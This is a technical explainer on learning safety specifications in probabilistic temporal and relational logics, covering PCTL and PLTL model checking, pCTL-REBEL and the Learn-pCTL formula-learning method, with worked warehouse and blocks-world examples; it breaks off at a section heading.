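# Learning safety properties in probabilistic and logical languages for decision-making agents

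## What does it mean for an agent to learn what is safe?

Research on learning safety properties, a topic in artificial intelligence, aims to have a computer work out, from examples or from people's answers, a precise statement of what an agent must avoid. An agent is any program or robot that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. The statement is a formula, such as "with probability at least 0.9, no collision within the next 20 steps", in a language that combines logic with probability. Given a model of the agent's surroundings, a computer can calculate whether a particular way of acting satisfies the formula.

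A safety notion is any formal statement, written by hand or learned, that separates safe from unsafe states, behaviours or ways of acting. It becomes a specification when someone gives it to a checking program or to the agent. Usually a separate program does the learning by searching for a formula that fits the evidence, and the agent receives the formula afterwards. No accident has to occur for this learning to take place.

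### A warehouse with water and rubidium

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small imaginary chemical warehouse. It holds six objects, each a water container, a rubidium container or a separator. Rubidium, a metal, reacts explosively with water, so a stack that contains both must have a separator between them. The only action is to move an object, which succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. A separator that lands on another object stays there permanently.

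A state is a full description of the warehouse at one moment: what each object is, what rests on what, and which objects have nothing on top. A Markov decision process (MDP) lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Many MDPs also include a reward for each step, but Rens and colleagues leave rewards out because they are concerned only with what can happen.

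An MDP does not specify which actions the robot takes. The robot chooses them using a rule called a policy. Suppose a water container stands directly on a rubidium container, and the policy is to move the water to an empty patch of floor, try again after each failure, and do nothing once the move has worked. Fixing the policy removes the choice of actions and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has only states and transition probabilities. The two states that matter here are "touching" and "apart". From "touching", the chain moves to "apart" with probability 0.9 and stays in "touching" with probability 0.1. Once it reaches "apart", it stays there.

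A trace is a recorded or possible sequence of states. The trace that begins touching, touching, apart has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that the containers still touch after three attempts is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

### Describing objects instead of numbering states

The simplest way to describe a state is propositional, which means giving each state its own symbol or a list of yes-or-no facts about particular named objects. This works badly once there are many objects. *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021) reports that the blocks world, the stacking puzzle on which the warehouse is based, has 501 states with five blocks and over 58 million with ten.

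A relational description uses objects, relations between them, and variables. The fact on(w1, r1) means that container w1 rests on container r1. The pattern on(X, Y), wat(X), rub(Y), with capital letters for variables, matches every state in which some water container rests on some rubidium container. One pattern can stand for many states. With three blocks, the pattern "A lies on B, and nothing lies on A or C" covers six states.

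Rules about kinds of objects also apply to new objects, which may matter more for safety than the saving in computation. A rule about any water and any rubidium applies at once to a container that arrives tomorrow, whereas a rule about w1 and r1 does not. But a person or sensor still has to determine whether the new container holds water. Researchers call this link between symbols and the world "grounding", and if the link is wrong, even a logically perfect formula is useless. A formula is also limited to the relations in its vocabulary, so an agent with no relation for "leaking" cannot learn a rule about leaks.

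### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three of them do most of the work in this field.

G means "always", so G apart is true of a trace if the water and the rubidium are apart in every state. F means "eventually", so F apart is true if they are apart in at least one state. U means "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) explains x U y as true if y eventually holds and x holds until that point. An example is "no water on the rubidium, until a separator lies on it". English speakers easily miss that this formula is false if the separator never arrives, even if no water ever arrives, and that it places no condition on what happens after the separator is in place.

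A superscript sets the horizon, which is the maximum number of steps, so F≤3 apart is true if the containers come apart within three steps. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is either true or false of a single trace. The logics PCTL and PLTL add a probability threshold, so P≥0.9[F≤3 apart] is true if the containers come apart within three steps with probability at least 0.9.

### Two senses of "safe"

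In everyday speech, safe means unlikely to cause harm. Computer scientists also use "safety property" in a technical sense that has nothing to do with harm as such. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea informally in 1977: a safety property is one by which some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite traces. P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P,

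there is a number i such that, for every continuation β, the trace σ[..i]β is also outside P.

Here σ[..i] is the first i states of σ. In words, every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the sequence of states up to that point a bad prefix.

G apart passes this test because the first contact between water and rubidium violates it, whatever happens afterward. F apart fails the test because even after a million steps of contact, the robot might separate the containers on the next one. Alpern and Schneider call a property like F apart a liveness property, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "until" combines the safety property "no water before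 the separator" with the liveness property "the separator arrives".

So a requirement can be a safety property in the technical sense but not in the everyday sense, or the reverse. Serving customers in the order in which they arrive is a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt when a shop breaks the rule. "The robot will eventually separate the containers" may sound like a safety requirement to a warehouse manager, but it is a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because F≤3 apart has definitely failed if the containers are not apart by the end of the third step. Any formula about traces with a fixed horizon is a safety property for the same reason, whether it begins with F or with G.

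The definition can be used to design an alarm. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed that, for a large class of safety properties, one can build an automaton that reads a trace state by state and gets stuck at the moment the violation becomes irreparable. In this warehouse, the alarm for G apart would go off at the moment of the explosion, so an agent that wants to prevent contact has to predict it.

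The definition of a safety property needs some care when forecasts involve probability. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) replaces the single trace with the whole tree of possible futures, with a probability on each branch. A property is then a safety property if every system that violates it does so irreversibly within some finite depth of its tree. "The probability that water ever touches rubidium is at most 0.01" qualifies, because if the true probability is higher, the probability accumulated over finitely many steps will already exceed 0.01. The same statement with "less than" instead of "at most" does not qualify, because the accumulated probability may stay below 0.01 at every finite depth and equal it only in the limit.

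### Judging a state, a trace or a policy

"Is this safe?" can be a question about three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

An expert can sometimes judge whether a state is safe from the state alone. For example, a photograph is enough to tell whether water is resting on rubidium. Usually, though, she judges a state by where it may lead. In the set-up of Rens and colleagues, she marks a state as dangerous if she believes that the system, starting there, will get into a dangerous situation within k steps with at least a given probability. Her answer depends on the policy, since the same arrangement of containers may be harmless with a careful robot but not with a careless one. If she knows the policy, she can label the state with that policy in mind. If she does not, the formal language of Rens and colleagues counts a state as satisfying a formula when at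 least one policy makes the formula true. This guarantee is weak because a state can pass when a careful policy exists, even if the robot follows a different one.

The question can also be about a trace, such as the log of Tuesday's shift. Whether water touched rubidium during the shift is a yes-or-no question, and an LTL formula is the natural way to express it.

The question can also be about a policy or a whole system. The answer then depends on the probabilities of all possible traces, so a single log cannot settle it. Under the retry policy above, one log in a thousand will show the containers still touching after three attempts, and anyone who saw only that log would judge a good policy to be bad. A reckless policy can also produce a log with no failures. For this reason, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*,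 learn from entire Markov chains, each marked good or bad, rather than from individual traces.

### Why both logic and probability

Logic alone cannot distinguish well between the retry policy and a policy that tries the move once and then gives up. If the specification requires that the containers certainly separate within three steps, every policy fails, because each move can fail. If it requires only that they might separate, both policies pass. If it requires them to separate with a probability of at least 0.99, the retry policy passes, with a probability of 0.999, and the single-attempt policy fails, with a probability of 0.9.

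Probability alone is no better, since a probability has to be assigned to some event. A logical formula can specify that event, including its timing and the objects involved. Yang and colleagues give the example of a machine that must, with probability above 0.95, give a warning before it shuts down. A single risk score would lose the required order of the warning and the shutdown.

The combination introduces new sources of error. The model's probabilities have to be roughly right, and somebody has to choose the threshold and the horizon, which are easy to misjudge. For example, an agent that only just meets the requirement "no collision within 20 steps, with probability at least 0.9" in each successive stretch of 20 steps has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 200 steps without a collision.

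### Why learn what one could write?

In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Writing specifications by hand is tedious and error-prone. Roy and colleagues add that it requires a detailed understanding of the system.

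Researchers make these mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers on LTL and found that turning English into formulas was the most common source of errors. Their project began at a talk where a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, which neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed.

Rens and colleagues provide an example of their own, apparently unintentionally. They want to express that lithium and water-based substances must be in different trucks within 20 steps, with 80 per cent certainty. Their formula uses G≤20, which by their definitions means that the containers are in different trucks throughout the 20 steps, but the English sentence calls for F≤20. Their variables also mean "there is some", so the formula is true if one lithium container and one water container are kept apart, even if another pair shares a truck.

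The main argument for learning safety properties is that people can often recognise danger more easily than they can define it. A warehouse manager who doesn't know temporal logic can still look at fifty arrangements and point out the ones that worry her. Rens and colleagues name three uses for the formula learned from such examples: people can read it as a short summary of the domain, engineers can check a policy against it, and an agent can plan to avoid what it rules out.

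Neider and Roy describe several weaknesses of learning from examples. Labels may be wrong. Examples of bad behaviour may be impossible or dangerous to collect, as with autonomous vehicles and medical devices. If all the examples are good, the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which permits everything. With both good and bad examples, fitting is too easy, because a long formula can always list how the good traces differ from the bad ones. Learning programs therefore look for short formulas, which is sensible, but a short formula that fits fifty examples may still not be what the manager had in mind.

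### The tasks, and where the programme came from

The work divides into four tasks. First, a person chooses a language and writes safety notions in it, either as temporal formulas or as a probabilistic logic program, which is a set of logical rules and facts, some with probabilities attached. ProbLog is the main language for such programs. Second, a learning program finds the formula or fills in the probabilities. Third, the agent uses the result, often through a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions or makes them less likely. Fourth, a checking program verifies whether the agent's policy meets the specification. A mistake in either of the first two tasks carries over into the other two because, as Greenman and colleagues point out, a tool will apply a property whether or not it is the one the user wanted.

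One origin of this programme is statistical relational AI, or StarAI, which studies agents with imperfect sensors in a world of objects, relations and chance. The field did not traditionally deal with safety, but Wen-Chi Yang's doctoral thesis at KU Leuven, *A StarAI Approach to Safety in Learning Systems* (2023), applied its methods to the subject. The thesis has three parts: the program pCTL-REBEL, which verifies relational MDPs; the method Probabilistic Logic Policy Gradient, which builds a safety specification into an agent's training; and a faster way to learn the probabilities in a probabilistic logic program. In Yang's description of the programme, people first specify the desired behaviour in logic. Rens and colleagues, including Yang, worked on learning the formula itself and used pCTL-REBEL to test each candidate.

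## How is safety written and checked in probabilistic temporal logic?

A program can check a safety formula only if the formula has an exact meaning. PCTL and PLTL differ in where probability may appear in a formula, and this changes what an engineer can require of a robot.

### Where the probability goes

PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a trace. A path formula appears only inside the operator P. With φ for a state formula and ψ for a path formula, the step-bounded part of PCTL has this grammar:

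φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ

Here a is any basic fact, such as "apart", and p is a probability. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⋈ is one of ≥, >, ≤ and <. The operator X means "in the next state". A trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies φ₁ U≤k φ₂ if φ₂ holds in some state sᵢ with i ≤ k, and φ₁ holds in every state before sᵢ. In a Markov chain, P≥p[ψ] holds in a state if the traces that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p.

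"Eventually" and "always" can be written in terms of "until". F≤k φ is short for true U≤k φ. G≤k φ means φ is not violated within k steps, so its probability is 1 minus the probability of F≤k ¬φ. In a Markov chain, P≥0.8[G≤20 apart] is therefore equivalent to P≤0.2[F≤20 ¬apart].

A PLTL formula has the form P⋈p[φ], where φ is any LTL formula. Roy and colleagues also combine such formulas with "and" and "or". Their version of LTL has no step bounds, but nested X operators can express them. For example, G≤2 apart can be written as apart ∧ X(apart ∧ X apart).

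In PLTL, a single P can cover a whole sequence of events. For example, in a task adapted from Roy and colleagues, a robot must fetch coffee from a machine and bring it to an office. The PLTL formula P≥0.85[F(coffee ∧ F office)] requires the whole errand to succeed with probability at least 0.85. PCTL requires a P in front of every temporal operator, so the nearest PCTL formula is P≥0.85[F(coffee ∧ P≥0.85[F office])]. If the robot reaches the machine with probability 0.9 and gets from there to the office with probability 0.89, the PCTL formula is true because both probabilities are at least 0.85, but the PLTL formula is false because the whole errand succeeds with a probability of about 0.8.

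PCTL can also express the requirement that the agent stay out of precarious states. For example, P≥0.9[G≤20 P≥0.95[F≤3 apart]] means that, with probability at least 0.9, the warehouse will spend the next 20 steps only in states from which, with probability at least 0.95, the containers will be apart within three steps. PLTL cannot express this directly, because P never appears inside its temporal operators.

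Separate thresholds in PLTL can also guarantee less than they appear to. Roy and colleagues give the formula P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration] for a robot that should deliver coffee without bumping into a decoration. The failed deliveries and the collisions may fall on different traces, so the formula guarantees only a probability of 0.8 that the robot delivers the coffee and avoids the decoration. An engineer who wants a joint probability of 0.9 has to put both requirements inside one P.

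### Counting back from the horizon

To check a step-bounded PCTL formula on a Markov chain, a program works backwards from the horizon. Let x_j(s) be the probability that φ₁ U≤j φ₂ holds from state s, with j steps left:

x_j(s) = 1, if φ₂ holds in s;

x_j(s) = 0, if φ₂ fails in s and either φ₁ fails too or j = 0;

x_j(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{j−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′, otherwise.

The probability y_j(s) that φ always holds, from s through the next j steps, is simpler to compute. With no steps left, y₀(s) is 1 if φ holds in s and 0 otherwise. With j steps left, y_j(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · y_{j−1}(s′) if φ holds in s, and 0 otherwise. When one P operator is nested inside another, the program evaluates the inner one first and then treats the result as an ordinary property of states.

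Suppose the warehouse robot keeps rearranging things after separating the water from the rubidium, and each action leaves them apart with probability 0.97. Then y₀ is 1, y₁ is 0.97, and y₂ is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0, or about 0.94. The second term is zero because contact permanently violates "always apart". y₂₀ is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, so P≥0.8[G≤20 apart] is false. The formula would be true with a horizon of 7 steps, where the probability is about 0.81, but false with 8, where it is about 0.78.

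Checking PLTL formulas takes extra steps, because the robot's location alone may not show how far it has got through a sequence. Being in the office counts as success only after a trip to the coffee machine. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, explains how a program translates the LTL formula into an automaton that records how far a trace has got. The automaton for the coffee errand needs three states: no coffee yet, coffee fetched, and coffee delivered.

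The program then forms the product of the automaton and the Markov chain. Each state of the product is a pair, made of a location and a stage of progress, so the office now appears both as "office, no coffee yet" and as "office, delivered". What remains is to find the probability of reaching a "delivered" pair. Say that from the machine the robot returns to the office with probability 0.8 at each step, stays where it is with probability 0.1, and slips and gets stuck with probability 0.1. If y is the chance of success from the machine and x the chance from the start, then

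y = 0.8 + 0.1y and x = 0.9y.

The solution is y ≈ 0.89 and x = 0.8, the figures used above. A realistic product has one such equation per state, possibly millions in total, and the program solves them numerically.

Some formulas concern what happens forever, such as "the robot visits the office again and again", so no single moment counts as success. The program finds the groups of product states that the chain can enter but never leave, checks which groups make the formula true, and computes the probability of ending up in one of those.

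### Some policy, or every policy

Now give the warehouse robot a second action, slower and more careful, that leaves the containers apart with probability 0.99. With two actions available the model is an MDP, and the recursion needs a rule for choosing between them:

y_j(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · y_{j−1}(s′), if φ holds in s.

Taking the maximum gives the best result any policy can achieve, and replacing "max" with "min" gives the worst. If the robot is always careful, the containers stay apart for 20 steps with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If it is never careful, the probability is 0.54, as before. All other policies give probabilities in between. There is little room for ordinary actions, since one among 19 careful ones still gives 0.801, but two give 0.785.

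So at least one policy satisfies P≥0.8[G≤20 apart], but not all do. The first fact is useful to a planner because it shows that the task is feasible, and the calculation also yields a policy that satisfies the requirement.

A claim that a deployed robot is safe needs more, because the robot may follow a different policy. If the robot's policy is fixed and known, the engineer can check the Markov chain it produces. If the policy may change, the claim has to cover every policy the robot could follow. This requirement is often too strict while all the actions remain available, because some of the possible policies are absurd, but the engineer can restrict the actions. Once she disables the ordinary action, every remaining policy keeps the containers apart with probability 0.82.

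*Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2013) covers both verifying a system and constructing a policy that meets a requirement. One property it mentions is that the maximum probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds is at most one in a million. Safety requirements usually take this form, which limits the probability of a bad outcome under every policy.

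Forejt and colleagues point out that choices in an MDP can represent not only the agent's decisions but also an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, or details that the modeller left out. Requiring only that some policy satisfies a property is sensible for choices the robot controls. Applied to a forklift driver in the same aisle, this requirement would assume that the driver always makes the move that suits the robot best. A model that contains both kinds of choice should separate them, which turns the MDP into a game between the robot and its surroundings.

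The notation makes it easy to confuse a claim about some policy with a claim about every policy. Yang and colleagues define P by the maximum probability over policies, for both ≥ and ≤. P≥p[ψ] then means that some policy satisfies ψ with probability at least p, while P≤p[ψ] means that every policy satisfies ψ with probability at most p. Rens and colleagues adopt this definition and use P≥α[G≤k φ] as an abbreviation for P≤1−α[F≤k ¬φ]. In a Markov chain, the two formulas are equivalent. In an MDP, the abbreviation taken literally covers every policy, although Rens and colleagues elsewhere explain P≥α as "there is a policy".

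The two-action robot passes P≥0.8[G≤20 apart] on the "some policy" reading, because one policy achieves a probability of 0.82. It fails on the literal reading, because the worst policy leads to contact with probability 0.46, above the permitted 0.2. Rens and colleagues also write that a formula learned without knowledge of the policy can be used for any policy. That would follow from the literal reading, but not from the one they explain.

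Policies may also need memory. When the coffee robot is in the office, it should leave if it has no coffee, but if it has coffee, it has finished. Roy and colleagues note that finite memory is enough for any LTL objective. In the product construction, the stage recorded by the automaton serves as that memory. For a step-bounded formula, the policy may also need to count the remaining steps.

### Setting the threshold and the horizon

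The threshold sets how much risk is acceptable and the horizon sets how many steps the requirement covers, so neither number means much without the other. A threshold of 0.8 over 20 steps requires the containers to stay apart with a probability of about 0.989 at each step. Rens and colleagues treat a step as a minute in their chemical example, so an eight-hour shift has 480 steps. Even the careful policy avoids contact for a whole shift less than 1% of the time. To reach 0.8 for the shift, the chance of contact would have to fall to about one in 2,150 per step.

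The horizon also affects which policy is best. Forejt and colleagues model a system that, after a start-up step, can attempt a task in two ways. A safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. A risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails completely. Suppose the requirement is success before any failure. With no deadline, always using the safe procedure eventually succeeds with probability 1, against 0.5 for the risky one. With a horizon of two steps, there is time for only one attempt, so the risky procedure is better. With four steps, the best plan is to try the safe procedure first and then, if it doesn't succeed, the risky one, which gives a total success probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. An engineer who sets a tight deadline may therefore unintentionally favour riskier policies.

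In the method of Rens and colleagues, the expert receives the threshold and horizon with the states she has to label, so someone has chosen both numbers before learning starts. Data about the warehouse cannot determine the threshold, because the threshold expresses how much harm is acceptable. That decision belongs to the people who answer for the harm or may suffer it, such as a safety officer, a regulator and the staff. The horizon should depend on how long people are exposed to the risk, not on how far ahead the software can compute in reasonable time.

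Engineers can calculate that, with the two actions above, no policy has more than a 0.82 probability of staying safe over 20 steps. If the safety officer requires 0.95, the careful robot can meet that requirement for only five steps at a time, so the options are a better gripper, a shorter job or not using a robot.

### Checking patterns in place of states: pCTL-REBEL

The recursion described so far computes a value for every state, which is infeasible for a blocks world with millions of states. pCTL-REBEL, by Yang and colleagues, runs the same recursion on relational patterns, which they call abstract states. It extends REBEL, an earlier method for planning with objects and relations.

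Its formulas belong to relational PCTL, whose basic facts may contain variables. A variable again means "there is", and different variables within one conjunction stand for different objects. For example, P≥0.9[X cl(A)] means that there is a block A that can become clear, with nothing on top of it, in the next step with probability at least 0.9. Negation is less intuitive, because ¬cl(A) means that some block is not clear, not that no block is clear. The "there is" reading suits goals better than prohibitions, which have to cover every pair of containers. Yang and colleagues name the lack of quantification across conjunctions as a limitation of the language.

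Actions are also written as patterns, so a single rule for move(A, B, C) covers every possible move in a world of any size. The rule applies whenever A and B are clear and A is on C. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, as in the warehouse, leaving A on B and C clear.

To evaluate F≤k on(a, b), which means getting block a onto block b within k steps, the program starts with an ordered list of two rules. The value is 1 for any state that matches on(a, b), and 0 for everything else. A state takes its value from the first rule that matches it. Each round of the recursion then has three parts:

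- The program reasons backwards through the move rule to find the patterns from which a move could lead to a pattern already on the list. One of them is "a and b are clear, and a lies on some Z".
- It combines the outcomes of each action, successful and unsuccessful, into the total probability of reaching the goal.
- It sorts the results from the highest probability to the lowest, deletes any pattern that a better rule already covers, and drops the names of the actions.

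After one round, the pattern "a and b are clear, and a lies on some Z" has the value 0.9. After two rounds, its value rises to 0.99 because the robot can try again, and patterns with one other block in the way have the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After k rounds, the program returns the patterns whose values meet the threshold.

Yang and colleagues work through one round for X on(a, b), which requires a to lie on b after exactly one step. The round reduces twelve rules about patterns and actions to six about patterns alone. One of the six gives a value of only 0.1 when a already lies on b and no other block can move. The model has no action for waiting, so the robot has to try to move a, and a stays on b only if the move fails. Anyone who writes an "always" formula should check whether the model lets the robot wait.

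The same recursion can also handle prohibitions. An engineer can give the program the dangerous pattern, some water container on some rubidium container, as if it were a goal. For each state pattern, the program then computes the highest probability that any policy could cause such contact within 20 steps. From states where this value is at most 0.2, the robot has at least a 0.8 probability of avoiding contact for those 20 steps, whichever policy it follows and whichever pair of containers is involved.

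### A supply of objects without end

A warehouse may handle an unlimited number of containers over the years, and a model with infinitely many objects has infinitely many states. Model checking for such models is undecidable in general. Yang and colleagues make it decidable by assuming that each state involves at most b objects. In their example, a robot can add blocks to a table from an unlimited supply and take them away, but the table has room for only b blocks at a time.

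Blocks that neither the formula nor the action rules mention by name are interchangeable, so swapping one for another changes no probability. States that differ only in such swaps behave identically, and one pattern with variables can represent infinitely many of them. Only finitely many patterns have at most b terms, and Yang and colleagues use this interchangeability to prove that checking a formula on these patterns gives the same answer as checking it on the infinite model. The only change the program needs is to discard any pattern with more than b terms.

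The method is sound for formulas with a fixed horizon, meaning that its answers are correct for the given model. It is not sound for formulas with no horizon, because the program repeats the recursion only until the values almost stop changing, and values that change slowly may still be some way from their limit. Yang and colleagues say that the approximation is precise in practice, but this is not a guarantee.

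### How well it works

Yang and colleagues tested an unoptimised prototype of pCTL-REBEL on an ordinary laptop-class processor, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per run. They compared it with two leading model checkers, PRISM and STORM, which need a separate state for every arrangement of named blocks. The test formula was P≥0.5[F≤10 on(a, b)]. PRISM handled at most 8 blocks, or about 400,000 states, and STORM 9 blocks, or 4.6 million. pCTL-REBEL handled 15 blocks, which corresponds to 66 trillion states. Its running time levelled off as the number of blocks grew, because beyond a certain size extra blocks add no new patterns that matter to the formula.

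They also ran it with an unlimited supply of objects, both in the blocks world and in a "box world" where trucks carry boxes between cities:

| Requirement | World | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| a on b within 10 steps, moves never fail | blocks | 11 |
| a on b within 10 steps, moves fail one time in ten | blocks | 226 |
| c stays on d until a is on b, within 5 steps | blocks | 7.1 |
| a formula with three levels of P | blocks | 1,554 |
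| a box eventually reaches Paris | boxes | 0.7 |
| a truck stays in Paris until the box is there, within 5 steps | boxes | 0.365 |

Constraints can make checking faster because they rule out patterns early. With a horizon of 7 steps, a version of the "a on b" formula took 18.5 seconds to check, and adding the condition that c stays on d until then cut the time to 0.7 seconds. Nested formulas are slow to check, and lengthening the horizon of an inner P slows checking more than lengthening that of an outer one.

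The comparison with PRISM and STORM favors the relational method because the blocks are interchangeable, there is only one kind of action, and the formula names just two blocks. In the box world, the result of 0.7 seconds depends on trucks being able to drive from any city to any other. When Yang and colleagues added a road map, the cities were no longer interchangeable because each had its own connections. The running time then grew exponentially with the size of the map, and the program could handle at most 8 cities within the time limit. A warehouse with fixed aisles, loading bays and one-way lanes is probably more like the road map than the blocks.

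## How can a safety formula be learned from states an expert has labelled?

Rens and colleagues built Learn-pCTL, a program that takes states an expert has labelled safe or dangerous and searches for a formula that is true of the safe ones and false of the dangerous ones. It generates candidate formulas one at a time and checks each with pCTL-REBEL, a model checker that finds the states in which a given formula is true. Rens and colleagues present Learn-pCTL as the first method for learning relational PCTL formulas from positive and negative examples.

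### What goes in and what comes out

The user has to supply:

- a relational MDP;
- the labelled examples;
- the threshold α and the horizon k;
- a maximum length for the formula.

The program returns every formula it finds of the form P≥α[F≤k φ] or P≥α[G≤k φ], where φ is a list of atoms joined by "and". An atom is a basic fact, such as on(X, Y), and the length of a formula is its number of atoms. The language has no "not", "or" or "until", and no P inside another P. It also leaves out upper limits such as P≤0.1, because pCTL-REBEL looks for the policy that maximizes the probability, and few states would satisfy an upper limit under that policy.

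The program therefore chooses only φ and the operator, F or G, because the user has already fixed everything else.

An example can be a pattern instead of a complete state. If the expert marks on(X, b) as safe, she labels every state in which something is on b as safe. She may not intend this if b contains rubidium. A formula is consistent with the examples if every state that matches a safe example satisfies it and no state that matches a dangerous example does.

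The labelling instructions are flawed because they apply α to the chance of danger, while the learned formula applies it to the chance of a good outcome. When α is 0.9, the expert marks a state as dangerous only if the chance of danger is at least 90%, so a state with an 80% chance of an explosion counts as safe. But the formula allows at most a 10% chance of failure. The two would agree if the expert marked a state as dangerous whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 − α.

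Rens and colleagues illustrate the difference a known policy makes with an examiner who labels traffic situations while assessing a driver called James. The formula learned from her labels describes James's driving. An expert with no particular driver in mind would produce a guideline for everyone, such as always driving slowly enough to stop before a red light. The examiner could then compare James's formula with that guideline. The second expert labels a state safe if some policy leads from it to a safe situation, and unsafe if some policy leads to an unsafe one. Most traffic situations meet both conditions, so this rule often doesn't determine the label.

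### From a general formula to a specific one

The search starts from the empty formula, which is true of every state, and makes it more specific using four operations:

- Lengthening adds an atom with new variables, so on(X, Y) becomes on(X, Y), on(Z, W).
- Unification makes two variables the same. If Z becomes Y, the two separate pairs become a single stack: on(X, Y), on(Y, W).
- Instantiation replaces a variable with the name of an object, so on(X, Y) becomes on(X, c).
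- Globalization turns F into G.

One route to the target of the first experiment passes through these values of φ, each inside P≥0.9[F≤3 φ]:

1. on(X, Y)
2. on(X, Y), on(Y, Z)
3. on(X, Y), on(Y, Z), rub(X)
4. on(X, Y), on(Y, Z), rub(X), sep(Y)
5. on(X, Y), on(Y, Z), rub(X), sep(Y), wat(Z)

The first is true if the robot can get any object onto any other. The last requires a rubidium container to be on a separator that is on a water container.

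Unifying two variables in a pattern may not produce a special case of that pattern, because different variables stand for different objects. For example, on(X, Y), rub(Z) requires a rubidium container in addition to X and Y. If X is on Y and is the only rubidium container, this pattern is false but on(X, Y), rub(X) is true, so the second pattern is not a special case of the first. Learn-pCTL therefore adds an atom and unifies one of its variables in a single step, which lets it reach on(X, Y), rub(X) directly from on(X, Y).

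A naive search would also generate the same formula many times. To avoid this, the program puts the relations in a fixed order and adds atoms only in that order. The warehouse has five relations, which gives 126 combinations of five atoms, not counting the choice of variables and constants. The program also numbers each candidate's variables from left to right. When formulas differ only in variable names and the order of atoms, it keeps one. For example, cl(X), cl(Y), on(X, Z) and cl(X), cl(Y), on(Y, Z) both mean that two objects are clear and one of them lies on a third, so the program checks only the first. Users can also exclude formulas that make no sense, such as one in which an object rests on itself.

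### Why one missed safe example ends a branch

Refining a formula can exclude states but never add new ones. So if a candidate is false of one safe example, all its refinements are false of that example too, and the program can skip them. Rens and colleagues illustrate this with a security robot that should find a suspicious package within ten steps with probability 0.9. If it can't do this from one of the safe examples, the program doesn't need to check whether the robot can find the package and also take it to a safe area.

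For the same reason, the program checks the F version of a formula before the G version. An arrangement that lasts for three steps must also occur within three steps. This ordering saves one check each time, far fewer than the thousands that cutting a branch can save.

Dangerous examples don't allow this kind of pruning. When a candidate is true of a dangerous example, the program rejects it but keeps refining it, because a more specific formula may exclude the example.

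### Three theorems and a gap in the proof

Rens and colleagues state three theorems about Learn-pCTL:

- Soundness: if the language contains a formula consistent with the examples, every formula the program returns is consistent with them.
- Completeness: if a consistent formula exists within the maximum length, the program returns it.
- Termination: the program stops after a finite time, because formulas cannot grow beyond the maximum length and each has only finitely many unifications and instantiations. This assumes a finite supply of object names.

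The first two theorems depend on a test that compares patterns, because the program can't examine every state that matches an example. pCTL-REBEL returns a list of patterns that satisfy the candidate formula, and Learn-pCTL accepts the candidate if every safe example is a special case of some pattern on the list and no dangerous example is. This test isn't equivalent to consistency, although the proof treats it as if it were. A dangerous example can overlap with a pattern on the list without being a special case of it, and any state in the overlap is then dangerous but still satisfies the candidate.

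The first worked example in the paper has this problem. The dangerous example is `on(X, b), on(b, c)`, and the list contains only `cl(a), on(a, Y)`. The paper accepts the candidate, even though both patterns match a state in which `a` is clear and on `b`, and `b` is on `c`.

The problem also affects the experiments. A typical dangerous example has a rubidium container directly on a water container, two more water containers, and a separator resting on something. Suppose everything except the rubidium stands on the floor. The robot can put the separator on a second water container and then move the rubidium onto the separator. It needs two successful moves in three steps, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The target formula is therefore true of a state labelled dangerous, although the program counts the target as consistent.

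A correct test would check whether the example and the pattern can match the same state. The target formula would have failed that test on this example. The existing test is correct for dangerous examples that describe complete states without variables.

The shortcut can also reject a good formula. Suppose a world has just three blocks, the safe example is "something lies on b", and the list contains "a lies on b" and "c lies on b". The two patterns together cover the example, but the example is not a special case of either one, so the program discards the formula and everything below it.

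The search is also complete only up to a maximum length that the user chooses, so if the program returns nothing, a longer formula might still have worked. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) shows how to calculate when a search of this kind can stop, for several logics including PCTL on Markov chains. It measures a formula's size by the number of different subformulas. If two subformulas are true in exactly the same states, the smaller can replace the larger, so the smallest formula that fits never needs both. In the simplest case, n states allow at most 2ⁿ different sets of states, so the smallest formula that fits has at most 2ⁿ different subformulas. For the 501 states of the five-block world, the limit would be 2⁵⁰¹. No computer could search that far, so for a warehouse the bound is useful only in theory.

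### The chemical warehouse

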